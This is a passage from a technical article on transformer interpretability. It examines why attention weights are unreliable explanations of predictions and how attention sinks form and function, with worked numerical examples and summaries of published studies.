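| From the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simpler model more than the weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks the adversarial weights were much worse. So the original weights do carry information about which words matter for the task.

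The two findings are compatible. Trained weights can indicate relevant words on average, even if a particular weight is weak evidence of how much a particular prediction depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone looking to attention weights for the one faithful explanation of a decision.

### One head and three tokens

In those classifiers, a single attention layer sat just before the output. In a transformer, the weight is one factor in what one head writes, and the three-word text "red green blue", with the same weights as before, shows how much the other factor matters. Suppose that full attention to "red" would add 0.1 to the logit of some next word, full attention to "green" would add 3.0, and full attention to "blue" would subtract 1.0. Write e_j for this effect per unit of attention. It equals u · W_OV x_j, where u is the direction that the unembedding reads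 for the word in question and the final rescaling stays fixed. Each token's contribution is then A_ij e_j:

| Token | Attention weight | Effect per unit | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.844 | +0.1 | +0.084 |
| green | 0.114 | +3.0 | +0.343 |
| blue | 0.042 | −1.0 | −0.042 |

The head adds 0.385 in total, and most of it comes from "green" rather than from the token with 84 percent of the attention.

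"Without this token" can mean two things, though. Deleting the token's message while keeping the other weights fixed changes the logit by exactly the contribution in the table, with its sign reversed. Masking the token, as Serrano and Smith did, also redistributes its weight among the other tokens. With "red" masked, the weight on "green" rises to 0.731 and the head adds 1.92 instead of 0.385. Attending to "red" has little direct effect on the logit, but it takes weight from "green", which would otherwise have a much larger effect. Attention sinks are the extreme case of a position that takes up weight and adds little.

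An importance score therefore has to be defined for a specific intervention whose effect it predicts. The attention weight doesn't predict the effect of either deleting a token's message or masking the token. "Red" has the highest attention weight, but deleting its message lowers the logit by only 0.084, and masking it raises the logit by 1.54.

### The length of the message

The simplest correction accounts for the length of each message vector. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of A_ij W_OV x_j, including the value bias, in BERT, a 2018 transformer that has no causal mask and so reads text in both directions. They used 992 Wikipedia passages, each made of two paragraphs with a separator token after each paragraph.

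Earlier work had found that many BERT heads give the separator very large weights, and that changing those weights hardly affects the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its message tended to be, so the product of the two stayed small. Across all heads, the rank correlation between attention weight and message length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06, or practically none, for ordinary tokens.

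For ordinary words, then, message length doesn't systematically cancel the attention weight, but it still varies. A typical message was between 0.78 and 1.22 times as long as the average for its head. Rare words had longer messages than common ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its message length, but 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter messages, which attention patterns don't show.

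Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a transformer to translate German into English, used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from, and checked the guesses against alignments made by people. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8 percent, and choosing the one with the longest weighted message gave 25.0 percent. A standard alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 percent. Averaged over all layers, the error rates for the two attention methods were 68.5 and 60.4 percent, so correcting for length does not make a layer useful for alignment if it does something else.

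Many tools for inspecting models multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector v_j and draw the result, called a value-weighted pattern. This differs slightly from what Kobayashi and colleagues measured and is less reliable, because the length of v_j depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates inside the head. Two heads that do exactly the same thing can therefore have different value-weighted patterns. The length of the message W_OV x_j does not depend on that choice.

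### Direction, sign and cancellation

A message's length does not measure its direction. A long message at right angles to u does not directly change the logit of that word. It may still matter if a later head or MLP layer reads its direction, but it may have no effect otherwise. Both cases are possible because each head reads only a few directions, and finding out which one applies means examining or intervening on the later components.

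*Contribution Weights* (2026) combines the attention weight with the relative length of each vector and with a cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The study scored each token by its average contribution to all later positions, removed tokens according to these scores, and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. The new measure did better than raw attention weights and two value-weighted versions for every model, dataset and removal rate tested. This is good evidence that direction adds useful information beyond length. But a message can point the same way as the rest of a head's output and still be irrelevant to the prediction one wants to explain.

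Lengths are also never negative, so they hide the sign of an effect. In the table, "blue" lowers the logit, but a pattern weighted by length would show only that its message is fairly long. Some heads mainly lower the logits of the tokens they attend to, which researchers call copy suppression, so a bright square in such a head's pattern marks a token that the head makes less likely.

Messages can also cancel each other. If a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each and their messages are equal and opposite, the head writes nothing, even though both weights and both messages are large. The same can happen between components, when one head writes a vector and a later one writes its negative. Ablating one of them would then have a large effect, although the two together had none. Self-repair by backup heads can have the opposite result, where ablating a head that contributed a lot has little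 effect because the backup heads compensate.

### Different patterns with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) works out a more general consequence of cancellation. The paper calls a head's attention weights identifiable if one could recover them from the head's output, and shows that this isn't possible for long texts.

The three-token head is enough to show this. Assume that it writes only to the one logit, so that its output is a single number. Now replace its weights by 0.044, 0.334 and 0.622. The output is

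0.044 × 0.1 + 0.334 × 3.0 − 0.622 × 1.0 ≈ 0.385

which is what it was before, up to rounding. The share of "red" has dropped from 84 percent to 4, the share of "blue" has risen from 4 percent to 62, and nothing downstream could detect the difference.

In general, take a row a of the attention pattern over n positions, and stack the n messages as the rows of a matrix T, so that the head's output is aT. A change ã to the weights is invisible if it meets three conditions:

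- ãT = 0, so the output stays the same.
- The entries of ã add up to 0, so the new weights still add up to 1.
- No entry of a + ã is negative.

All the messages pass through a value vector of width d (64 in BERT), so T has rank at most d. The first condition therefore imposes at most d independent constraints on n numbers, and the second adds one more. When n is larger than d + 1, at least n − d − 1 independent directions remain. The third condition removes none of them, because a softmax gives every unmasked position a positive weight, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps all the weights positive. For a head of width 128 and a text of 8,000 tokens, the weights could change in at least 7,871 independent directions without affecting the output.

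Brunner and colleagues suggest removing this invisible part by subtracting from each row its projection onto the directions that satisfy ãT = 0. They call the result "effective attention". In BERT, it is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. Effective attention lacks the peak on separator tokens that ordinary attention has in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. It is harder to read than ordinary attention because its entries can be negative and its rows need not add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps each row's sum at 1.

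Different attention patterns can produce the same output, but how much this matters depends on the research question. A researcher who records a pattern doesn't need to recover it from the output, because the head computed exactly those weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, counting an alternative pattern only if the head's own queries and keys could produce it. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights that no trained model had computed. Brunner and colleagues' argument still shows that two very different patterns may have the same effect on the rest of the network, so a difference between patterns doesn't necessarily mean a difference in what the head does.

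### Why gradients can also fail

Gradients did better than attention weights in the tests of Serrano and Smith, and they seem a natural replacement. They have a blind spot of their own, which comes from the softmax. Let z be the head's total effect on the logit, the sum of all the A_ij e_j. Differentiating with respect to the attention score s_ij gives

∂z / ∂s_ij = A_ij (e_j − z)

For "red" this is 0.844 × (0.1 − 0.385) = −0.24, so a slightly higher score for "red" lowers the logit, consistent with the effect of masking it. The formula works well for small changes, but its value is close to zero when the softmax is saturated. This happens for a token with a tiny weight, however large e_j is, because A_ij is a factor in the formula. It also happens for a token with nearly all the weight, because z is then almost equal to e_j.

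Suppose there are only two tokens, "red" with a score of 8 and "green" with a score of 0, and the same effects per unit as before. The weight on "green" is 0.0003. If a patch raises the score of "green" by 10, a straight-line estimate from the gradient predicts that the logit will rise by about 0.01. The weight on "green" actually jumps to 0.88, and the logit rises by 2.55.

This is a practical problem for attribution patching, a fast substitute for patching that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component without rerunning the model for each one. *AtP* (2024) found many false negatives of this kind (components with large real effects but small estimated ones), especially among queries and keys. It greatly reduced the number of false negatives by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

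Another option is to add a second-order term, which accounts for curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies one only to components where a diagnostic suggests the estimate is unreliable. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this corrected 19.0 percent of components and reduced the median error by 30.1 percent. On the smaller Pythia-410M, it corrected 7.0 percent and reduced the error by 10.1 percent. These figures come mostly from components other than queries and keys. In the two-token example, a second-order estimate would still predict a rise of only about 0.06, because a saturated softmax has almost no slope or curvature.

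*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α), which is 8 in the example. Patching in a whole activation from another input often doesn't change the score that much, but a direction that researchers have trained to produce a large effect can. In the study's measurements, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of ordinary patching, while the side effects of the trained directions came largely from changes in the attention weights. A trained intervention can therefore switch a head's attention to a token that it would otherwise have given little weight, and reveal little about what the model normally does.

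### Averaged weights and fitted weights

Researchers still use attention weights to explain what language models do, often by averaging over all heads. These averages can be nearly the same even when the model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. When the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, the average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both.

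*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted into a model's context. Only one kind affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the kind that received the most attention. The comparison covers 36 matched cases and one layer, so it is weak evidence by itself. In both studies, averaging could also have hidden a few heads whose attention did matter.

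Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from that possibility. In one of their examples, the model Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the field goals in an American football match. Head 4 of layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the distances that appear in the answer, while two other heads attend to parts of the report that seem unrelated. An average mixes all three. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead give every head its own coefficient θ and score a source s, such as a sentence in the context, by

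score(s) = the sum, over all heads, of θ_head × (the head's attention to s)

where the attention is the total over the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. To find the coefficients, they delete random sets of sources from a collection of training examples, measure how probable the original response remains after each deletion, and adjust θ until the scores predict the results. This takes many runs of the model, but only once. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights that the model has computed anyway.

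One test of the scores removes the k highest-scoring sources and measures the drop in the log-probability of the response. Another removes random sets of sources and checks whether the scores predict how the effects rank. The fitted scores performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new text, while using a fraction of the compute, even for models where a plain average of the attention weights was quite inaccurate. Using the scores to cut unimportant passages from the context also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents.

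*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out a flaw in comparing such methods with tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. These tests keep more of the text for a method that gives higher scores overall, which makes it look more faithful than it is. Removing a fixed number of sources, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, avoids this. The 2026 paper also proposes a method that combines attention with gradients, similar to the product of gradient and attention weight that Serrano and Smith tried in 2019.

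The best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about importance is that fitted coefficients succeed. Fitting calibrates the weights against ablations, using one coefficient per head. A coefficient can discount a head that rarely matters, but it can't correct for differences between the messages within a head. In the three-token example, a positive coefficient ranks the tokens "red", "green", "blue", and a negative one reverses the order. No single coefficient can produce the order of their actual contributions, which is "green", "red", "blue". The score sums over all heads, so other heads may make up for the error. A head can also get a large coefficient because it reliably attends to the tokens that matter, even if a different head moves the information.

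## What attention sinks do

In many heads of a large language model, most of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found this in Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia, and named such a position an attention sink (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). Others had noticed similar patterns earlier. For example, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators in BERT combine large weights with short messages.

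### How much attention the first token gets

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts. They counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
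| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The last figure is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80 percent of the attention. The figure still implies that the first token gets at least 62 percent of the attention on average. The middle layers had fewer strong sinks than the other layers.

The first token in these prompts is a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS), a special marker that many models place before every text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that the first token also acts as a sink in OLMo, a model that has no such marker. In their test text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", a full stop also became a sink. Averaged over the heads of layer 24, the first token and the full stop together received more than 90 percent of the attention.

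### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Some heads attend to a specific kind of token, such as an earlier mention of the same name, and often the context contains none. Ideally, the head would then write nothing. But its attention weights add up to 1 however poor the matches are, so it still writes a weighted average of the messages.

A sink solves this problem if its own message is close to zero. Take the text "red green blue" again, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, and put a sink with a score of 5 and a zero value vector in front of it. The exponentials of the three original scores add up to 23.8, and the exponential of 5 is 148.4, so the sink gets 148.4 / 172.2 of the weight:

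| Token | Score | Weight without the sink | Weight with the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 5 | – | 0.862 |
| red | 3 | 0.844 | 0.117 |
| green | 1 | 0.114 | 0.016 |
| blue | 0 | 0.042 | 0.006 |

The weights on the three words keep their ratios, so "red" still gets 7.4 times the weight of "green". But all three weights are now 14 percent of what they were, and so is the head's output. With the effects per unit assumed earlier (+0.1, +3.0 and −1.0), the head used to add 0.385 to the logit and now adds 0.053.

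In general, if S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores and c is the sink's score, then

output with the sink = S / (S + exp(c)) × output without the sink

The fraction in front equals 1 minus the weight on the sink, and it scales the head's output depending on the text. If the score of "red" rises from 3 to 8, the sink's weight falls to 5 percent and the head writes at 95 percent of full strength. The sink therefore gives the head a standard that doesn't depend on the other words, which the softmax alone doesn't provide. A word has to score well above the sink's score of 5 before the head writes much.

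The formula also shows why sinks weaken in long texts. If a thousand other tokens each have a score of 0, S is 1,000, and a sink with a score of 5 gets only 13 percent of the weight. It would need a score of 8.7 to get back to 86 percent. Consistent with this, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that their measure of sink strength tended to fall as texts got longer.

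### Losing the sink in a long conversation

Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to limit the memory a model uses to generate text. The model stores keys and values for each token in a KV cache, which grows as the text gets longer. When they kept only the most recent tokens in the cache, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose sharply as soon as the text outgrew the cache and the initial tokens dropped out. Putting the initial tokens back returned perplexity to its earlier level.

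Losing sinks does a lot of harm even though they contribute almost nothing to the output. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax denominator, which loses a large term. In the three-word example, dropping the sink multiplies the head's output by about 7, even though the sink's message was zero. Many heads that had written almost nothing would start writing at full strength at once. Deleting only the sink's message would have no effect.

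StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, along with a window of recent ones. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes the method as discarding everything in between, regardless of content. Retaining the sinks keeps perplexity stable over very long streams, but the model can no longer attend to the discarded tokens.

### Small messages and dormant heads

Guo and colleagues tested the zero-message assumption in Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the lengths of the messages W_OV x_j over all layers and heads. On average, the BOS token's message was much shorter than those of other tokens. Gu and colleagues likewise found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than other tokens', although its residual stream vector is unusually long (a massive activation). They also found that its keys are short, and they attribute its high attention scores to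 the small angle between its key and the queries of later tokens.

A short message shows that a head writes little when it attends to the sink, but not that the head ever does anything else. Showing that requires finding a head that switches. Barbero and colleagues describe one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. This head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. Among the tokens they plotted, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore writes almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

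Guo and colleagues built a small task with the same structure. In a stream of letters, each letter is usually sampled with fixed probabilities, taken from Shakespeare, that depend on the letter before it. After a trigger, which is a "t", an "e" or a space, the next letter is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. They trained a model with one attention head and one MLP layer on this task. The head attended to the previous position at triggers and to the start token everywhere else.

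Guo and colleagues then set each component's output to zero in turn. Without the head, the model did worse than random guessing at the copying but predicted the ordinary letters as well as before. Without the MLP layer, it was close to random on the ordinary letters but still much better than random at copying. So the head was responsible for the copying and had no measurable effect at the positions where it attended to the start token. They call a head active when its output is large and dormant when its output is small.

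Guo and colleagues found the same switching in a real model, Llama 2 7B, where it depends on the kind of text. Head 25 of layer 16 attends to a variety of tokens in code from GitHub, but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Setting the head's output to zero made the model clearly worse at predicting code but made little difference on Wikipedia. This is better evidence than the attention pattern or the message length alone, because it compares one head on two kinds of text and the ablation agrees with the pattern on both. They chose this head because the conditions that make it active are easy to describe, and they say other heads have more nuanced ones.

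### Does a softmax head need a sink?

A head can use an attention sink to output almost nothing. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that for one task a head can't do this instead by balancing its attention weights so that the vectors it moves from different positions cancel, or by making all of those vectors small.

Each text in this task begins with a start token and has one trigger at a random later position. The other tokens, and the trigger too, carry random numbers. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out the start token. At every other position it has to output zero. The theorem for a single attention layer takes any two small numbers ε and δ, and states that if the model's worst error is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

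A_i1 ≥ 1 − ε at every position i except the trigger

so nearly all the attention goes to the start token wherever the head should be silent.

The proof relies on a token's message being the same whichever position attends to it. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start token and must write zero, so the start token's message must be close to zero. Suppose the head gives substantial weight to an ordinary token at a later position where it should also write zero. That token's message must then be close to zero too. Other tokens' messages can't be relied on to cancel it, because the same token may appear in a shorter text without them. But with a message this small, the head's output at the trigger would be almost the same for two texts that differ only in this token, even though their averages differ.

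Ran-Milo also shows that the softmax creates the need for a sink. With ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1, a single layer can solve the task perfectly with no attention on the start token. Trained one-layer models behaved as the theorems predict. The softmax model put nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

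The guarantee is much weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a sink, at one or more of the positions where the model should output zero. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention. The proof covers only this artificial task, in which the content is random and the output must be almost exactly zero.

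A simplified model that Guo and colleagues analysed shows how much the randomness matters. In it, a head doesn't need a large sink, because the start token's message can cancel the sum of the others. This works only because their analysis assumes that the count of each letter never changes, so the sum is always the same. In Ran-Milo's task the sum is different every time, so no fixed message could cancel it. Real text lies somewhere between the two. The theorem helps explain why language models develop sinks, but it doesn't show that every head needs one.

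### Keeping tokens apart

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks benefit the whole network by limiting over-mixing. Each head averages messages from several positions, and if many layers do this, the vectors at different positions can become hard to tell apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the corresponding problem in graph neural networks to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls at first and end up as one colour. In transformers, the softmax contributes to over-mixing because it never gives any position a weight of exactly zero.

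Their argument concerns how strongly the final vector at position j responds to a small change in the starting vector at position i. They derive an upper bound of the form

sensitivity ≤ C^L × the sum, over all paths from i to j, of the product of the weights along the path

where L is the number of layers and C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. At each step, a path can move to another position through the layer's heads or stay where it is through the residual stream. Consider a path that moves through one head in each of three layers. If each head gives the relevant token a weight of 0.844, the product is 0.60, and if a sink reduces each weight to 0.117, the product is 0.0016. The bound treats the weights as fixed, as in a frozen attention pattern, so it leaves out any effect the change has on where the heads attend.

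Barbero and colleagues predicted from this that sinks would be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama figures are consistent with the first prediction, although the three models differ in depth and number of heads as well as size. To test the second, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. The models trained on 128 tokens at a time had practically no sinks. Sinks became much more common as the texts got longer, then leveled off, while the models predicted held-out text about equally well.

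They also tested the mechanism more directly by changing one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". With BOS in place, the change had a limited effect on the vectors at other positions, but without BOS it spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother. In prompts that asked the model to add up more and more numbers, the final vectors also stayed further apart when BOS was present.

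Another of their experiments shows a weakness in the comparison. In small models trained with BOS always in first position, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the loss on held-out text from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model had more or less stopped working. If removing BOS damages Gemma in a similar way, some of the extra spreading may come from giving the model input it was never trained on. When BOS was not fixed in first position during training, whatever token came first became the sink and the model worked normally, so BOS itself isn't essential.

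The over-mixing account is compatible with the idea that sinks silence individual heads, because a network mixes little when most of its heads are silent at most positions. It is still unclear whether training produces sinks because they limit mixing, or whether less mixing is a by-product of heads that have nothing useful to write, and the experiments on text length don't settle this. Sinks can't be the only way to limit mixing, since Ran-Milo notes that some designs, such as gated attention, have no sinks.

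### Do sinks carry information?

All of this suggests that a sink is an empty position. A BOS token in first place can attend only to itself, so at any given layer its vector is the same for every text. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) conclude in *BOS Summary* that this vector, which later tokens keep attending to, carries no information about the input.

The vector that a head copies from BOS is the same for every text, but the head multiplies it by an attention weight that depends on the text. If m is this constant vector, the head adds A_i1 m at position i. Unless m is exactly zero, a later layer could in principle read from this how inactive the head was. Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a bias, which is a constant that a layer adds whatever its input, but the amount of m that the head adds varies with the input.

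Sinks at later positions are less restricted, because they can attend to the text before them. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) argues that these sinks write something useful, through a mechanism it calls "catch, tag, release". The sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, its message adds the same large component (the tag) to each of them, and later layers use the tag to pick those tokens out.

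They give a construction with two attention layers that averages the numbers after a separator. Every token has two coordinates, one for the number and one for the tag. A number x starts as (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is large. In the first layer, the score between two tokens is just the dot product of their vectors, so every later number gives the separator a score of s. The value matrix removes the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second. Here are the vectors for the text "4, 9, separator, 2, 6", with s = 100:

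| Token | Before the first layer | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 0) |
| 9 | (9, −1) | (9, 0) |
| separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) |
| 6 | (6, −1) | (6, 99) |

The numbers 2 and 6 attend almost entirely to the separator, and its message, (0, 100), gives them their tag. The numbers 4 and 9 come before the separator, so the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. In the second layer, the last token attends only to tokens with a large second coordinate, so it gives 2 and 6 a weight of 0.5 each and outputs their average, 4.

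In the first layer, the attention pattern looks just like that of a dormant head, with nearly all the weight on one meaningless token. But the vector the head adds from this sink has a very large norm, and this solution to the task depends on it. The vector carries no content from the text, but a later layer uses it to identify tokens that come after the separator. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that tasks like averaging "necessitate" this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that one setting of the weights uses it successfully, so a different solution might not use it.

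Zhang and colleagues' evidence from a real model comes from Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium. In head 6 of layer 3, two tokens of a prompt acted as sinks. When the researchers reduced the attention output to its main directions of variation, the tokens grouped by which sink they had attended to. The grouping was still visible in the residual stream at layer 17.

One test of whether the model uses the tags compared ways of compressing it to half its size. The model improved less with worked examples in the prompt when compressed by either of two methods that lost some of the sinks than when compressed by a method that preserved them. With one of those two methods, up to five examples brought no improvement. This is weak evidence that tags help a model keep the examples separate, because the methods differ in much more than their effect on sinks. Removing only the tag from the residual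 stream at layer 17 would be a more direct test.

The causal mask normally prevents the first token, BOS, from attending to the rest of the prompt, so BOS carries no information about it. Zhu and colleagues tested whether BOS could pass such information to later tokens if it had any. Their method lifts the mask for BOS in a single layer while the model reads the prompt. It changes nothing else and needs no training. They tested it on four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Compared with the same step-by-step prompting alone, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose by between 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points. The gains are small, with standard deviations of around 1 point, but they appeared in all four models, so later tokens can evidently make some use of the information in BOS.

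Once BOS held information about the prompt, it also received less attention, and tokens with content received more. The change to the BOS vector affects its key as well as its message, so the changed key alone could have lowered the attention scores. The drop therefore doesn't establish that heads attend less to a sink because it is no longer empty.

Zhu and colleagues cite other research on vision-language models, with mixed findings. Some of it finds sinks on image tokens that contain little information. OutRo, a method for models that handle video and sound, is based on the idea that sinks can carry global information about the input. It too relaxes the causal mask at sink positions, but its developers reported that this step alone brought only marginal gains.

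Zhang and colleagues don't think their account contradicts the earlier ones. They suggest that the first-token sink turns heads off, while later sinks, which depend on the text, do the tagging. This removes most of the conflict, but findings about later sinks still differ. Guo and colleagues found that the messages of one later sink, the full stop in OLMo, shrank during training to well below those of ordinary tokens. In the head from Phi-3 Medium, the later sinks wrote something large enough to group the tokens. The two results may both be right, since they come from different models and layers. Whether a sink's message is negligible therefore has to be measured in the head in question, because position alone doesn't determine it.

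### Reading a pattern that contains a sink

If a sink's message is close to zero, the weight on it measures how inactive the head is at that query position, and the remaining weight scales the head's output. In that case, a head that puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token is doing very little at that position, and there is no reason to look for an explanation in the first token's meaning.

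Researchers often make such patterns easier to read by hiding the sink's column and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1. In the three-word example, this gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 again, the same pattern as a head with no sink. The rescaled row shows which words the head prefers, but it makes a head that gives those words only 14 percent of its attention look fully active. Showing the sink's weight next to the rescaled pattern is safer.

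Comparing attention weights between texts requires the same care, because a change in the sink's score alone changes the weight on every other token. Sinks also affect averages over heads. When most heads put most of their weight on the first token, the average weight on any other token is small, and a few active heads hardly change it.

The choice of texts also affects whether a head appears active. Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2 would look useless to someone who tested it only on Wikipedia. Specialized heads show their function only on texts where it applies. Induction heads, for example, attend to the first token when there is nothing to match. A low attention weight on the sink doesn't prove that a head is active either, because the vectors the head copies from the other tokens may be small or cancel out.

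## How attention sinks form and how designs remove them

A position becomes an attention sink when its attention score is high for almost every query. Its key must therefore match the queries of even unrelated tokens. In GPT-2, much of this match comes from a constant that each head adds to its queries. Llama models have no such constant and form sinks another way.

### The query bias in GPT-2

Once the biases are included, the attention score has four terms. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, isolate the one that favours certain source positions whatever the query:

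Δ_j = b_Qᵀ W_K x_j

Here b_Q is the query bias. In most of the deeper layers, Δ_j was far larger at the first position than elsewhere. Δ_j does not depend on the attending tokens, so it can brighten the whole first column of an attention pattern.

The vector x_1 contains information about both the first token's identity and its position, and either could make Δ_1 large. GPT-2 encodes position by adding a learned vector p_j to the token's embedding before the first layer. To follow this vector through the first MLP layer, Ran-Milo and colleagues define an "effective positional encoding":

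EPE_j = p_j + MLP₁(p_j)

This is the first MLP layer's response to the position alone. An MLP layer is non-linear, so its response to a token and a position together may not equal the sum of its responses to each. They therefore compared EPE_j with the change that adding p_j makes for real tokens. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. It fell to 0.76 at the first position when they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, so EPE_1 is a good but inexact approximation.

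EPE_1 is close to zero in most of its 768 coordinates, but three of them (138, 378 and 447) are massive activations, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Δ_j is the dot product of x_j and W_Kᵀ b_Q. In almost all layers, the entries of W_Kᵀ b_Q are also largest at those three coordinates, which makes Δ_1 very large.

### Ten conditions on 300 texts

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They used 100 film-review sentences, 100 maths problems and 100 pieces of code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of 12. They list ten interventions, one of which is the unchanged model.

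| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace p₁ with p₂ at the first position | 0.017 |
| Swap the directions of EPE₁ and EPE₂ in the first MLP layer's output | 0.035 |
| Swap the directions of p₁ and p₂ in the same output | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip every MLP layer | 0.283 |
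| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the key weights for the three extreme coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

For comparison, heads that spread their attention evenly would give the first position about 0.034.

The sink depends on the first token's position, not its identity. Erasing the token's identity changed almost nothing, while giving it the second position's vector removed the sink completely. Later layers use a processed form of the positional signal. Swapping the raw directions p₁ and p₂ after the MLP layer had no real effect, but swapping the processed directions did, so p₁ matters mainly as input to the first MLP layer.

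The test on the key weights is also convincing because it has a good control. Zeroing the three columns of W_K that matched the extreme coordinates reduced the sink by a third, while zeroing three random columns did not reduce it at all. Skipping every MLP layer or removing every position vector provides weaker evidence, because both changes push the model far outside its training conditions and attention could shift for many other reasons.

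Without query biases, the first position still received 0.251 of the attention, about seven times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components, which they haven't identified, also contribute.

They also point out that no part of this circuit is essential to sinks in general, since other models have sinks without query biases, without MLP layers or without positional encoding. A model without b_Q could, for example, replace it with a constant component shared by every residual vector, which W_Q would turn into a constant part of every query.

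### Massive activations in Llama and Qwen

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied how sinks form in Llama and in Alibaba's Qwen models. Massive activations are central to sink formation in these models too, but a different computation produces them.

In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes extreme values into a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. These values persist because later layers write values two to three orders of magnitude smaller to those coordinates. The MLP in layer 31 then cancels the extreme values by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the extreme values appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers.

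The MLP layers in these models multiply two linear functions of their input, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the affected coordinates, Sun and colleagues approximate the output as

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalised input, s is a direction that all these coordinates share, and λ_k is a large constant for coordinate k. A token whose vector points along s gets extreme values in all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions. For most tokens, s · x is close to zero and nothing unusual happens.

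The first token points along s because it can attend only to itself. Each head gives it a weight of 1 and applies W_OV to it, so the early attention layers transform it the same way in every text. Training can set these matrices so that they turn almost any token towards s. Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry in first position, and at least 98 percent produced massive activations in each of seven models. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Full stops and newlines can be exceptions because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

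### From extreme values to a constant key

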